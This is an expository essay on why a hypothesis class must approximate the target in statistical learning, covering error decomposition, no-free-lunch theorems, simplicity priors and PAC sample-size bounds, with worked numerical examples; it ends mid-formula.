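# Why a hypothesis class must come close to the truth: approximation theory and the justification of model classes in statistical learning

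## The learning problem and its three sources of error

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of prediction from examples. A learning method receives a finite set of examples, each an input paired with an output, and returns a function that predicts the output for new inputs. It picks this function from a fixed set, the hypothesis class, which might contain all straight lines, all decision trees up to a certain depth, or all functions that a neural network of a given shape can compute. Someone has to choose the class before the method can learn from the data, and that choice needs a justification. The usual justification is that the class contains a function close to the true one. The strength of this justification depends on the other sources of error, so the standard analysis splits the learner's error into three parts.

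### Risk and the target function

*On the Relationship Between Generalization Error, Hypothesis Complexity, and Sample Complexity* (Niyogi and Girosi, 1994) uses the example of a robot arm. The input x lists the positions, velocities and accelerations of the joints, and the output y is the torque at one of them. Measurements are noisy, so the same x can give different values of y, and the relation between them is a probability distribution. This distribution is unknown, and the learner has only n pairs (x, y) drawn independently from it.

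A loss function sets the penalty for a wrong prediction. With the squared loss, predicting f(x) when the output is y costs (y − f(x))². The risk R(f) is the expected loss of f on a new pair, and the Bayes risk is the lowest risk that any function at all could reach. Under squared loss the function that reaches it is the average output for each input, f₀(x) = E[y | x]. This is the target function. Around it the risk of any other function splits in two:

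R(f) = E[(f(x) − f₀(x))²] + E[(y − f₀(x))²]

The cross term vanishes because, at any given x, the noise y − f₀(x) averages to zero. The right side is then the noise variance plus the mean squared distance between f and the target f₀. The noise variance is the Bayes risk, which no learner can remove, so the excess risk R(f) − R(f₀) equals the mean squared distance.

Since the learner cannot compute R, the common strategy is to minimise the empirical risk Rₙ(f), the average loss on the n examples. This fails if f can be any function, because infinitely many functions pass through every data point and so have zero empirical risk, whatever they predict elsewhere. Empirical risk minimisation therefore needs a hypothesis class F, and it returns the member of F that best fits the sample.

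### Adding and subtracting the best in the class

Four functions now matter. Besides the target f₀ there is f₁, the function in F with the lowest risk; f₂, the function in F with the lowest empirical risk; and f₃, the function that the training procedure really returns. Adding and subtracting the risks of f₁ and f₂ gives

R(f₃) − R(f₀) = [R(f₁) − R(f₀)] + [R(f₂) − R(f₁)] + [R(f₃) − R(f₂)]

or, in words, excess risk = approximation error + estimation error + optimization error. This is an identity and holds for any loss.

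The approximation error, which compares f₁ with f₀, comes from restricting the search to F. It depends on the class and the distribution, not on the sample. It is zero when the class contains the target, which theorists call the realizable case; agnostic analyses do not assume this. The estimation error, which compares f₂ with f₁, comes from judging the members of F by a finite sample, and the optimization error comes from imperfect training. The first two errors cannot be negative, but the optimization error can, because a function that fits the sample a little worse than f₂ may predict new data better (Rosenberg, 2018, *Excess Risk Decomposition*).

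Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added the optimization term to the split in 2007. They also tabulated how each error typically responds when the learner's circumstances change:

| Change | Approximation error | Estimation error | Optimization error |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data | unchanged | falls | no fixed direction |
| Larger class | falls | rises | no fixed direction |
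| More training | unchanged | unchanged | falls |

Only changing the hypothesis class affects the approximation error. Niyogi and Girosi write that if the class is too weak, the learner can at best converge to f₁ as the amount of data goes to infinity, and never recovers the target.

Bottou and Bousquet added the optimization error for a practical reason. Minimising Rₙ exactly takes a lot of computation, and that effort is partly wasted because Rₙ only estimates R. When the number of examples is the bottleneck, one can train until the optimization error is negligible, which leaves a trade-off between the other two errors. When computing time is the bottleneck, a rougher fit to more examples can give a lower total error. Much of the theory sets the optimization error aside. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes analyses that often assume exact minimisation,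 and the proofs it presents for all three errors concern a special architecture, parallel subnetworks trained by projected gradient descent.

### A parabola and a straight line

Let the truth be y = x², without noise, and let x be uniform on [−1, 1]. The Bayes risk is zero. Take as hypothesis class the straight lines a + bx. On this interval x and x³ average to 0, x² to 1/3 and x⁴ to 1/5, so a line has risk

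E[(x² − a − bx)²] = 1/5 − 2a/3 + a² + b²/3

This is smallest at b = 0 and a = 1/3, so the best straight line is the constant 1/3. Its squared error is 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45, about 0.089.

The approximation error, 4/45, does not depend on the number of examples n, but the estimation error does. With two examples, the least-squares line passes through both points, and the expected estimation error is 4/9, five times the approximation error. For large n it is close to 8/(35n), or about 0.0002 at a thousand examples. The total error is then 0.089 to three decimals, and a million more examples would not change that figure.

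Adding a term cx² to the class removes the approximation error entirely but leaves one more coefficient to estimate. Without noise this is easy, since three distinct points determine the parabola. With n examples and noise of variance σ², each coefficient adds roughly σ²/n to the estimation error. If the noise has standard deviation 3, which is large for a function that runs between 0 and 1, the straight line has the lower expected risk until the sample reaches about a hundred examples. So a class that misses the truth can be the better choice when data are few and noisy. Sutherland (2023), in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, considers the opposite extreme, in which polynomials of degree twenty are used to fit a quadratic truth. This class also contains the truth, but it has far too many coefficients to fit well.

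Rosenberg works out a case in which no class on offer contains the target. Points fall uniformly on a square, and a point is orange with probability 0.9 on one side of the diagonal and 0.1 on the other, so the best possible error rate is 0.1. The hypothesis classes are decision trees, which put one yes-or-no question after another about a single coordinate and can therefore only approximate the diagonal by a staircase. The depth of a tree is the number of questions on its longest path. With 1,024 examples Rosenberg found:

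| Maximum depth | Approximation error | Estimation plus optimization error | Error rate of the trained tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.026 | 0.176 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.144 |
| 6 | 0.006 | 0.042 | 0.148 |
| 8 | 0.002 | 0.061 | 0.162 |

Depths 4 and 6 are too close to separate, given Rosenberg's error margins, but depth 8 is worse than depth 4 even though the best depth-8 tree is nearly perfect. With 8,192 examples the depth-8 tree improves to 0.121, better than any result in the table, so a larger class becomes worth choosing as the sample grows. Rosenberg could fill in the approximation column only because the distribution was invented. With real data nobody knows f₀ or f₁, so only the total of the three errors can be measured.

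### Why this is not bias and variance

An older habit is to call the approximation error "bias" and the estimation error "variance". *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation* (Brown and Ali, 2024) cites papers, lecture notes and a textbook that equate the two pairs, and proves that they differ. Bias and variance are defined over many training sets. Under squared loss, the bias is the squared distance between the target and the average prediction of the models trained on these sets, and the variance is the spread of the individual models' predictions around that average.

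The parabola shows the difference with two examples per training set. The lines through random pairs of points average to the constant 0, while the best line is the constant 1/3. The bias is the mean of x⁴, which is 1/5, and the variance is 1/3, whereas the approximation error is 4/45 and the estimation error is 4/9. Both pairs add up to 8/15. By Brown and Ali's theorem, bias is the approximation error plus part of the estimation error, namely the excess risk of the average model over f₁ (here 1/9). Variance is the rest of the estimation error plus the optimization error. Brown and Ali also state that the two splits agree numerically for ordinary least squares because it is unbiased. The parabola is a counterexample, because least squares can be biased when the linear class does not contain the target. The difference between the two splits shrinks as the sample grows.

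A low bias does not prove that a model class comes close to the target, because an average of models can lie outside the class. For instance, the average of two step functions with one step each can have two steps, and may fit the target better than any single-step function does. Bias can then be zero while the approximation error is positive. Brown and Ali report this pattern in regression trees trained on 1,000 simulated data sets, where the bias vanished beyond depth 6 but the approximation error did not. The experiment is weaker evidence than the step-function argument because it used the best of the 1,000 trained trees in place of the best tree in the class, which overstates the approximation error.

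### Measuring the size of a class

To bound the estimation error one needs to know how far the empirical risk can stray from the risk. For one fixed function the law of large numbers settles this. But f₂ depends on the sample, so the bound has to hold for every function in the class at once. Suppose that |R(f) − Rₙ(f)| ≤ ω for all f in F. Then

R(f₂) ≤ Rₙ(f₂) + ω ≤ Rₙ(f₁) + ω ≤ R(f₁) + 2ω

where the middle step holds because f₂ has the lowest empirical risk. The estimation error is at most 2ω. (Niyogi and Girosi give the name "estimation error" to the gap |R − Rₙ| itself, which is why a factor of two appears in their bound.)

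For a finite class, ω grows with the logarithm of the number of functions, which is a crude measure. Sutherland applied it to a 100-megabyte network, counting every setting of its bits as a separate function, and calculated that guaranteeing an estimation error below 0.2 with probability one half would require 27.7 billion examples.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, laid the foundation for a better measure, the VC dimension. The VC dimension of a class of yes-or-no classifiers is the largest number of points on which the class can produce every possible labelling. For straight-line boundaries in the plane, it is three. If a class has VC dimension D, its ω is of order √(D/n), up to a logarithmic factor, for any distribution. Some classes have infinite VC dimension and therefore no such bound. Niyogi and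 Girosi mention sums of sine waves with free frequencies as an example.

Rademacher complexity depends on the sample. Each input gets a random sign, +1 or −1, and the complexity is how well the best-matching function in the class agrees with the signs, averaged over many draws. A class that can match random signs can also match noise. For networks, the complexity can stay small when the weights are small, even if there are many of them. Jiao and colleagues use bounds of this kind for networks with more parameters than examples.

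### Both errors in one bound

Vapnik and Chervonenkis had already separated the questions. Bottou (2013), in *In hindsight*, credits their later books with dividing arguments about learning into the approximation properties of the model, the estimation properties of the learning principle and the computational properties of the algorithm. In neural network theory the split took hold with Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, who bounded both errors for the same network. (Barron, too, calls them bias and variance.) For a network with one hidden layer of m nodes, d inputs and n examples, the expected squared error is at most of order

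C²/m + (md/n) log n

The approximation term is C²/m, where C measures how strongly the target oscillates and is a forerunner of the Barron norm. The other term bounds the estimation error, and md is roughly the number of weights. Adding nodes reduces the approximation term but increases the estimation term. Niyogi and Girosi proved a bound with the same structure, but a slower rate in n, for networks that sum Gaussian bumps. The journal version of their paper appeared in 1996.

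The two terms require different kinds of knowledge. Girosi notes in *Approximation Error and Approximation Theory* that the approximation error depends on the space in which the target lies, while the bound on the estimation error does not. We can calculate the estimation term, (md/n) log n, from the sizes of the network and the sample. The approximation term depends on C, a property of the unknown target, and if C is infinite the bound is vacuous. Anyone who relies on the bound therefore assumes, before looking at the data, that C is finite.

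## Showing that some assumption about the target is needed

Barron's bound is useful only if C is finite, which is an assumption about the target. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no learner, however clever, can do without some assumption of this kind. They concern classification, where the output is a label and a function's error is the probability that it mislabels a new input. The best-known version, in David Wolpert's *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), averages over all possible targets. Textbooks now usually prove a worst-case version, in which every learner fails on some target.

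### Averaging over all targets

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, explain the averaging version with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight possible inputs, and the label is "tasty" or "not tasty". Suppose the learner has seen six of the eight, none of them tasty. Four labellings of the other two bowls remain possible. Here is how two opposite learners do on the unseen bowls:

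| True labels of the two unseen bowls | Error if the learner predicts "not tasty" for both | Error if the learner predicts "tasty" for both |
|---|---|---|
| not tasty, not tasty | 0 | 1 |
| not tasty, tasty | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| tasty, not tasty | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| tasty, tasty | 1 | 0 |

Any other pair of predictions gives the same four errors in a different order, so every learner averages 1/2. The same holds for any other labels on the six seen bowls, so the average over all 256 possible targets is also 1/2. Wolpert's theorem extends this to noisy labels and to any finite set of inputs. If all relations between input and label are weighted equally, every learner has an expected error of 1/2 on inputs outside its sample. By this measure, a learner that picks the function with the most mistakes on the sample does as well as empirical risk minimisation.

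The exact tie depends on the loss. With labels 0 and 1 and the squared loss, a learner that answers 0 or 1 has an average loss of 1/2 on unseen inputs, while one that ignores the data and always answers 1/2 does better, with a loss of 1/4 on each.

### A bad target for every learner

In *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove the worst-case version, which does not weight the targets. For any learner and any sample size n below half the number of possible inputs, there is a noise-free target and a distribution of inputs for which the learner's error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

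Wu (2019), in *Bias-Complexity Tradeoff*, sketches the proof. A sample of n examples drawn uniformly from 2n inputs covers at most half of them, so a new input drawn the same way is unseen with probability at least 1/2. For any unseen input, the 2^(2n) possible labellings can be paired so that each pair differs only at that input. The learner receives the same sample under both labellings in a pair, so it gives the same answer and is wrong under exactly one. Averaged over all labellings, its expected error is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and at least one labelling has an expected error that large. If p is the probability that the error under this labelling is at least 1/8, the expected error is at most p + (1 − p)/8, which reaches 1/4 only if p is at least 1/7.

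The proof averages over labellings only as an intermediate step, so it does not need to assume that all targets are equally likely. Although the given learner does badly on the bad target, another learner that always returns that function has zero error on it.

### What a list of candidates changes

Twenty binary inputs have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible settings, so the theorem applies to every sample of fewer than 524,288 examples. Suppose, however, that the target is known to be one of 1,000 functions. The learner can cross off each function that disagrees with an example. A function with error above ε survives n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). Summed over a class F, the probability that any such function survives is at most |F|e^(−εn), where |F| is the number of functions. This is no larger than δ once

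n ≥ ln(|F|/δ) / ε

For an error of at most 1/8 with 95% confidence, n must be at least 8 ln(1000/0.05), or 80 examples. (Wu's notes give the condition 8 log(7|F|/6), which guarantees success with probability only 1/7.) A list of a million functions requires 135 examples. Without a list, all 2^1,048,576 functions are candidates, and the formula gives 5.8 million examples, more than five times the number of possible inputs.

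The no-free-lunch theorem still applies to the learner with the list. With 80 examples, the learner fails on some target on twenty bits, but that target is not among the 1,000 on the list. If the true target is not on the list, the learner is left with an agnostic guarantee, which compares it only with the best function on the list.

An assumption about the inputs can also help, because real inputs may be far more concentrated than those in the worst-case proof, which are spread evenly over 2n points. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) derives a sufficient sample size that grows roughly with the exponential of the data's Rényi entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For a uniform distribution, the exponential of this entropy equals the number of points. If nearly all the probability falls on a few thousand of the million inputs, a learner may need far fewer than 524,288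 examples.

The formula for n depends on the length of the list and not on which functions are on it. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider functions from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers, with arithmetic modulo 19, and a sample in which 4, 8 and 11 each map to themselves. The functions x and x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 both fit this sample. The first belongs to the class of straight lines a₁x + a₀, and the second to the class of cubics x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Each class has 361 members, so the formula gives the same n for both. But a line and a cubic of this form can agree on at most three of the 19 inputs, so if the true function is in one class, every function in the other has an error of at least 16/19 under uniform inputs.

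Most people would choose the lines, but the estimation bound gives no reason to prefer them. Finer measures of size give no reason either. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that adding the same fixed function to every member of a class leaves its Rademacher complexity unchanged, whatever the function is. Flipping the labels that every classifier in a class assigns on any fixed set of inputs also leaves the VC dimension unchanged. A small class protects against overfitting, but we need knowledge of the target to choose which small class to use.

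### Universal consistency and slow rates

Some learners are universally consistent, meaning that their risk approaches the Bayes risk as the number of examples n grows, whatever the distribution. Charles Stone proved this in *Consistent Nonparametric Regression* (1977) for a family of methods that includes nearest-neighbour rules, which predict the average or majority output of the k examples closest to a new input. The result holds for these rules if k grows without limit while k/n goes to zero.

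This is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem because the order of the choices differs. In Stone's theorem, we fix the distribution and then let the sample grow. In the no-free-lunch theorem, we fix the sample size and then choose a bad target, so a target that a learner fails on with a thousand examples may be easy for it with a million. Consistency therefore gives no guarantee at any particular sample size.

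It also doesn't guarantee any particular speed. Luc Devroye published the first slow-rate theorem in 1982, and a stronger version appears in the textbook *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* (1996), which he wrote with Györfi and Lugosi. In the stronger version, for any learner and any non-increasing sequence of positive numbers aₙ that starts at 1/16 or below and tends to zero, there is a single distribution, with Bayes risk zero, on which the learner's expected error is at least aₙ at every sample size n. The expected error can therefore stay at or above 1/16 for the first billion examples. The idea is to place probability on infinitely many points, with weights that fall off so slowly that a sizeable share always remains unseen, and to label the points without any pattern, so that the learner can only guess on the unseen share.

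Any stated rate of convergence therefore requires a restriction on the distribution. Universal approximation does not provide one. Ebtekar and colleagues call it misleading to cite this property as the reason neural networks work, because Gaussian kernel methods and histograms also have it.

### Are all learners equally justified?

Wolpert drew a much broader conclusion from the averaging version, that "all learning algorithms are equivalent". On his reading, the standard practice of cross-validation, which chooses the learner with the lowest error on held-out data, has no better formal justification than choosing the learner with the highest.

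Sterkenburg and Grünwald object first to the uniform average. If all labellings are equally probable, the labels of unseen inputs are independent coin flips whatever the sample contains, so averaging this way assumes that learning is impossible. Wolpert had anticipated this objection. He argued that other weightings of the targets are possible, but that as many favour one learner as favour its rival, so the user of an algorithm must show that the true weighting is a favourable one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the burden is on Wolpert, who gives no good reason for the uniform weighting, or even for supposing that targets are drawn from a distribution.

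Sterkenburg and Grünwald seem right to reject the uniform weighting, but doing so does not provide a better one, and the worst-case theorem does not depend on it. They accept that theorem but draw a weaker lesson from it, that any learner working from data alone fails on some problem where another learner would succeed.

Their main argument concerns the words "from data alone". Many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model, which for empirical risk minimisation is the hypothesis class. They argue that such an algorithm should be judged by how well it does relative to the class it receives. For a finite class F and n examples, the expected error of empirical risk minimisation is within √(ln|F|/(2n)) of that of the best function in F, for any distribution. With 1,000 functions and 10,000 examples, this bound is 0.019. A learner that maximises the empirical risk comes within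 the same distance of the worst function in F. This is a reason to prefer minimising to maximising for every class that is small enough.

This is consistent with Wolpert's theorem, which puts the two on a par, and the twenty-bit example helps show why. Suppose the labels of all 1,048,576 inputs are set by coin flips. Each of the 1,000 functions will then be wrong on about half of the inputs, and even the best and worst error rates will typically lie within 0.002 of 1/2. Empirical risk minimisation still finds a function close to the best in the class, as guaranteed, but the best is useless. The estimation error is small, and nearly all of the excess risk is approximation error.

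### What remains unjustified

A model-relative justification thus leaves the choice of model open. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023) uses the same kind of reasoning to defend a preference for simple hypothesis classes, and calls the result a "means-ends" justification. If the aim is to get close to the best function in a class, choosing a class of finite VC dimension makes this possible, but it doesn't guarantee that the best function is a good one.

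Asking for a reason to believe an assumption about the target leads back to the problem of induction. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no deductive proof can show that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, because there is no contradiction in supposing that they differ. An argument from the past success of such inferences would be circular, since it would already assume this resemblance. The no-free-lunch theorems are a mathematical counterpart to the deductive half of Hume's argument. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not claim to have answered Hume, but they follow philosophers such as Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha in holding that each inference rests on its own local assumptions rather than on a single principle that nature is uniform.

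In the robot-arm example, a local assumption might be that the torque varies smoothly with the joint positions. An engineer can defend this assumption using mechanics. That defence rests on earlier inductions, which rest on others, so the regress does not end. But unlike the uniformity of nature, the assumption is specific enough for the engineer to examine.

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that experience with earlier problems cannot justify the class without some prior assumption. Even if the learner is told the complete target after each problem, the rule that assigns a target to each problem number is itself an unknown function, seen at some inputs and not at others, so the no-free-lunch theorem applies to it unchanged. Past success is therefore evidence only for someone who already expects some regularities more than others. They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution, in which each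 creature is born with a fixed function on the 19 numbers and survives a day only if it answers that day's question correctly. If the first generation contains all functions in equal proportion, then only one in 19 of the creatures that survive the first three days also survives the fourth, which is the rate expected by chance.

### The reply from compressibility

A single, very general assumption about the target may be enough. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that real targets are compressible, and that one preference for simple functions can therefore serve many different tasks. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Programs are strings of bits, and few of them are short, so at most about one in a thousand binary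 labellings has a program 11 or more bits shorter than the labelling itself. A uniform average over targets is therefore almost entirely an average over targets with no pattern.

Simplicity enters the error bound as a soft version of the list of candidates. Every program is on the list, but longer programs receive exponentially less weight. With probability 1 − δ, a function whose program has K bits satisfies

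R(f) ≤ Rₙ(f) + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

The last term is 0.083 for a program of 1,000 bits, with 50,000 examples and 95% confidence. If the twenty-bit inputs are labelled without any pattern, the program length K is about a million bits and the bound is too large to guarantee anything. The assumption about the target is now that some short program comes close to it.

Goldblum and colleagues tested both halves of the argument. On the data side, they encoded a data set's labels as a trained network plus a record of its mistakes. For standard image collections and most of the tabular ones they tried, this encoding was far shorter than the plain list of labels, which is strong evidence against uniformly random targets. On the model side, they turned tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays into images, with one pixel per column, and trained image-recognition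 networks on them. The networks generalised although the images had no spatial structure, and a bound of the kind above accounted for most of their performance. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that required longer arithmetic formulas. Even copies of its predecessor GPT-2 with random, untrained weights favoured repetitive sequences.

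They also showed that one learner can handle cases that seem to call for different classes. They fitted high-degree polynomials with a penalty on each coefficient that rose with the square of its term's degree. These did at least as well as a low-degree polynomial on small samples, and at least as well as an unpenalised high-degree polynomial on large samples.

Two papers from 2026 dispute what this justifies. Ebtekar and colleagues agree that low complexity matters, but ask "low complexity relative to what, and why". Program length depends on the programming language. Any prior weighting of functions amounts to a preference for simplicity in some language, because a language can always be chosen that gives the favoured functions the shortest codes. If a language is chosen because it has worked on past data sets, the argument again rests on past success.

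Classical theorems connect the simplicity of a class to a small estimation error, but Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) write in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that they know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual function. Bounds like the one above are valid, but they are tight only if the functions that fit the data happen to be compressible in the chosen language, which is a substantive assumption about the problem. When it holds, this may be partly because people collect and arrange data in ways that leave simple patterns to find.

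It is also uncertain how general the preference can be. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite 2025 work by Teney and others, which found the simplicity bias of standard networks close to ideal for images but inadequate for some other tasks, including tabular data. This is consistent with the experiment with tables turned into images, because a bias can beat chance without being the best available. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) describe a different risk in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They model learning as compression, where a more complex function is preferred only if it shortens the encoding of the data by more than it lengthens the description of the function. With few examples, the function that gives the shortest total description may rely on a spurious shortcut, a feature that merely happens to accompany the label in the training data. More examples can rule the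 shortcut out. Several authors therefore look for narrower assumptions about particular domains, such as the compositional structure that some theories of deep networks attribute to real targets.

Ebtekar and colleagues instead try to do without an assumption about the target. They start from Solomonoff induction, a 1964 method that averages the predictions of all programs, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. The loss is logarithmic, so it is larger when the method gave less probability to what happened. Over a sequence of any length, the method's total loss exceeds that of any other program by at most roughly that program's length in bits. They also give the method all the information the observer has. They prove that another program can then do substantially better only if its code already contains information about the data that the observer lacks, and nobody can write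 such a program except by luck.

This is probably the most general answer, but it too only compares predictors with each other. It sets no limit on their error, so they would all fail in a world without patterns. The theorem also does not hold when error is measured by counting mistakes, and no computer can run the method exactly. Choosing a hypothesis class for an actual learner still requires an assumption about the target.

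## How close the class must come to the target

Even if some assumption about the target is unavoidable, it may not have to be strong. The usual assumption is that the hypothesis class contains a function close to the target. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap*, an essay on neural networks as approximators, gives an informal argument for it: if no model in the class comes close, it does not matter whether training finds the best one, or whether good results on the sample carry over to new data.

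1. A generalisation bound limits either the gap between a function's average loss on the sample and its risk, or the distance between the learner's risk and that of f₁, the best function in the class.
2. The learner picks its answer from the class, so its risk is never below that of f₁.
3. If f₁ has a high risk, even a tight bound of either kind certifies a poor result.
4. A promise of low risk therefore requires a class that contains a function of low risk.

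Under squared loss, "low excess risk" and "close to the target" mean the same thing. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) describes the second kind of bound as the classical concern, namely how large a sample must be before empirical risk minimisation approaches the best predictor in the class.

The argument is valid, but step 2 needs one qualification. Some learners are improper, meaning they can return a function outside the class used for comparison, such as a majority vote over several of its members. For these learners, the argument applies to the larger set of functions they can return.

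The conclusion requires only that the class come within the tolerance the promise allows, which it can do without containing the target exactly. This is a condition on the class itself and doesn't establish what anyone must assume beforehand.

### What "contain" can mean

The strictest requirement is that the hypothesis class contain every function that might be the target. Diochnos (2026) defines the realizable case this way in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*. A slightly weaker definition requires only that some function in the class have zero risk, so that function may differ from the target on inputs that never occur. The two definitions coincide if the guarantee must hold for every distribution of inputs, because one of those distributions puts all its weight on an input where the function and the target differ.

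A class can also come arbitrarily close to the target without containing it. Tsir Cohen, Hanneke and Kontorovich (2026), in *Realizable Bayes-Consistency for General Metric Losses*, give an example in which the inputs are the positive integers and the class consists of all functions that are nonzero at only finitely many inputs. The target g(k) = k is nonzero at every input, so it is not in the class. Let input k have probability c/k³, where c is about 0.83, and let the loss be the absolute difference. A function that equals g up to N and is zero afterwards has a risk of about 0.83/N. The infimum of the risk over the class is therefore zero, although no member attains it.

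Learning still succeeds, because a learner that memorises its examples and answers 0 everywhere else has a risk that tends to zero. Its expected risk is about 0.08 after a thousand examples and 0.008 after a million. But if the probabilities fall off as 1/k² instead, the sum of k × 1/k² diverges and every function in the class has infinite risk. The class and the target have not changed, so how close they are depends on how probable each input is.

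A class with zero infimum distance to the target contains the target if its functions depend continuously on parameters from a compact set, such as network weights confined to a fixed interval. Without such a limit, even a class of ordinary networks can come arbitrarily close to a target without containing it. For example, a single sigmoid neuron, 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), approaches a step function as the weight w grows, but no finite w gives the step exactly.

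A still weaker assumption is that the target lies in the limit of a sequence of growing classes. Statisticians call such a sequence a sieve, and the learner moves to a larger class as the sample grows. Rosenberg's decision trees, which approximate a diagonal boundary by increasingly fine staircases, form a sieve. For another example, suppose the target is f₀(x) = x on the interval from 0 to 1, with uniform inputs and noise of standard deviation 1/2. Class m contains the functions that are constant on each of m equal bins. Its approximation error is 1/(12m²), and its estimation error is roughly m/(4n).

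With a thousand examples, the best choice is nine bins, which gives a total error of about 0.0033. With a million, the best choice is 87 bins, and the total error falls to 0.000033. No class in the sequence contains the target, but the error tends to zero as the number of bins grows with the number of examples. If the learner keeps using nine bins, the error never falls below 0.0010, however many examples it has. Universal approximation gives the same kind of guarantee for neural networks, which can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region more and more closely as they get wider.

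In this example we chose the number of bins with knowledge of the target. Structural risk minimisation, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed in the 1970s, chooses the class from the data. For a sequence of finite classes F₁, F₂, … and a loss between 0 and 1, allot a share δ/2ᵏ of the permitted failure probability to class k. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function f in every class Fₖ satisfies

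R(f) ≤ Rₙ(f) + √((ln|Fₖ| + k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

The learner returns the function that minimizes the right-hand side of the bound. It moves to a larger class only when the better fit outweighs the larger penalty, and it does not need to know in advance which class is large enough. Goldblum and colleagues used a bound of the same form for short programs, with program length in place of the size and number of the class.

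A hypothesis class often needs only to come within a fixed tolerance of the target. An ε-cover is a set of functions such that every possible target lies within ε of at least one of them. Suppose the target labels x positive when x exceeds some unknown threshold between 0 and 1. There are infinitely many such targets, but under uniform inputs the 50 thresholds 0.01, 0.03, …, 0.99 form a cover with ε = 0.01. Restricting a learner to these 50 functions lowers the best accuracy it can reach by at most one percentage point. Diochnos points out that a cover is usually specific to a known distribution or family of distributions. If all the inputs instead fall between 0.39 and 0.41, half on each side of the true threshold, every function on the list is wrong half the time.

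### Learning with and without the assumption

Leslie Valiant introduced probably approximately correct (PAC) learning in 1984. In the realizable version, the labels come from a target function in a known class. A learner succeeds if, for every target in the class and every distribution of inputs, its risk is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of examples may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

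The agnostic version drops the assumption about labels, which may be noisy or bear no relation to any function in the class. It therefore guarantees only that the learner's risk exceeds that of the best function in the class by at most ε. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) credits this version to David Haussler's 1992 work and to Kearns and co-authors.

For yes-or-no classifiers, finite VC dimension suffices for both versions. An infinite class has infinitely many functions, so we cannot sum a failure probability over them as we would over a finite list. But on any n inputs, a class of VC dimension d produces at most

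C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

different labellings, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs out of n. For d = 3 and 100 inputs this is 166,751, out of about 10³⁰ conceivable labellings. The proof compares the sample with a second, imaginary sample of the same size, so that only the labellings of 2n points matter. Their number grows polynomially in n, while the probability that any one labelling is badly misleading falls exponentially. With enough examples, the empirical risk is therefore close to the true risk for every function in the class at once. The target plays no part in this reasoning, so it holds whether or not the class contains the target. If the VC dimension is infinite, the no-free-lunch argument applies to sets of inputs of any size, and no learner can succeed for all distributions.

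The assumption does change how many examples the learner needs. Take 1,000 functions, a tolerance of 1/8 and 95% confidence. In the realizable case 80 examples are enough, as in the twenty-bit example. In the agnostic case a single mistake no longer rules a function out, and the learner has to compare error rates. Diochnos gives the calculation for a closely related problem. The learner estimates each function's error rate to within ε/2, so that a function more than ε worse than the best cannot look better than it. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its mean, bounds the chance of a bad estimate by 2e^(−nε²/2) for each function. Summing over the class F gives

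n ≥ 2 ln(2|F|/δ) / ε²

which is 2 × ln(40,000) × 64, or 1,357 examples. With half the tolerance, the realizable count doubles to 159 and the agnostic count quadruples to 5,426.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) traces the realizable bound for VC classes to Blumer and co-authors in 1989. Their sample size for empirical risk minimisation grows as 1/ε, up to a logarithmic factor that Hanneke removed in 2016 with an improper learner. Agnostic learning instead requires a sample that grows as 1/ε², and empirical risk minimisation achieves the optimal sample size up to constants.

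The agnostic guarantee may be of little use. If the best of the 1,000 functions has an error rate of 40%, 1,357 examples guarantee only an error rate of at most 52.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. More data can lower this bound towards 40% but not below it. This example illustrates step 3 of the standard argument.

However, an observed error rate of 40% can come from noisy labels rather than a bad class. Suppose the class contains the true function and each label is flipped at random with probability η. Diochnos shows that a function with true error R then disagrees with the observed labels at a rate of η + (1 − 2η)R. With η = 0.4, the true function itself disagrees with the labels 40% of the time, even though the approximation error is zero. The flips leave the ranking of the functions unchanged, so the learner can still find a good one, but it needs 1/(1 − 2η)²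 = 25 times as many examples, about 33,910, to bring its error on the correct labels below 1/8.

### Closeness by degree

The gap between 80 and 1,357 examples might suggest that exact containment has a special value. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, show that the cost of missing the target rises gradually. For a class of VC dimension d whose best function has risk L\*, their learner's risk exceeds L\* by at most a constant times

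√(L\*(d + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n

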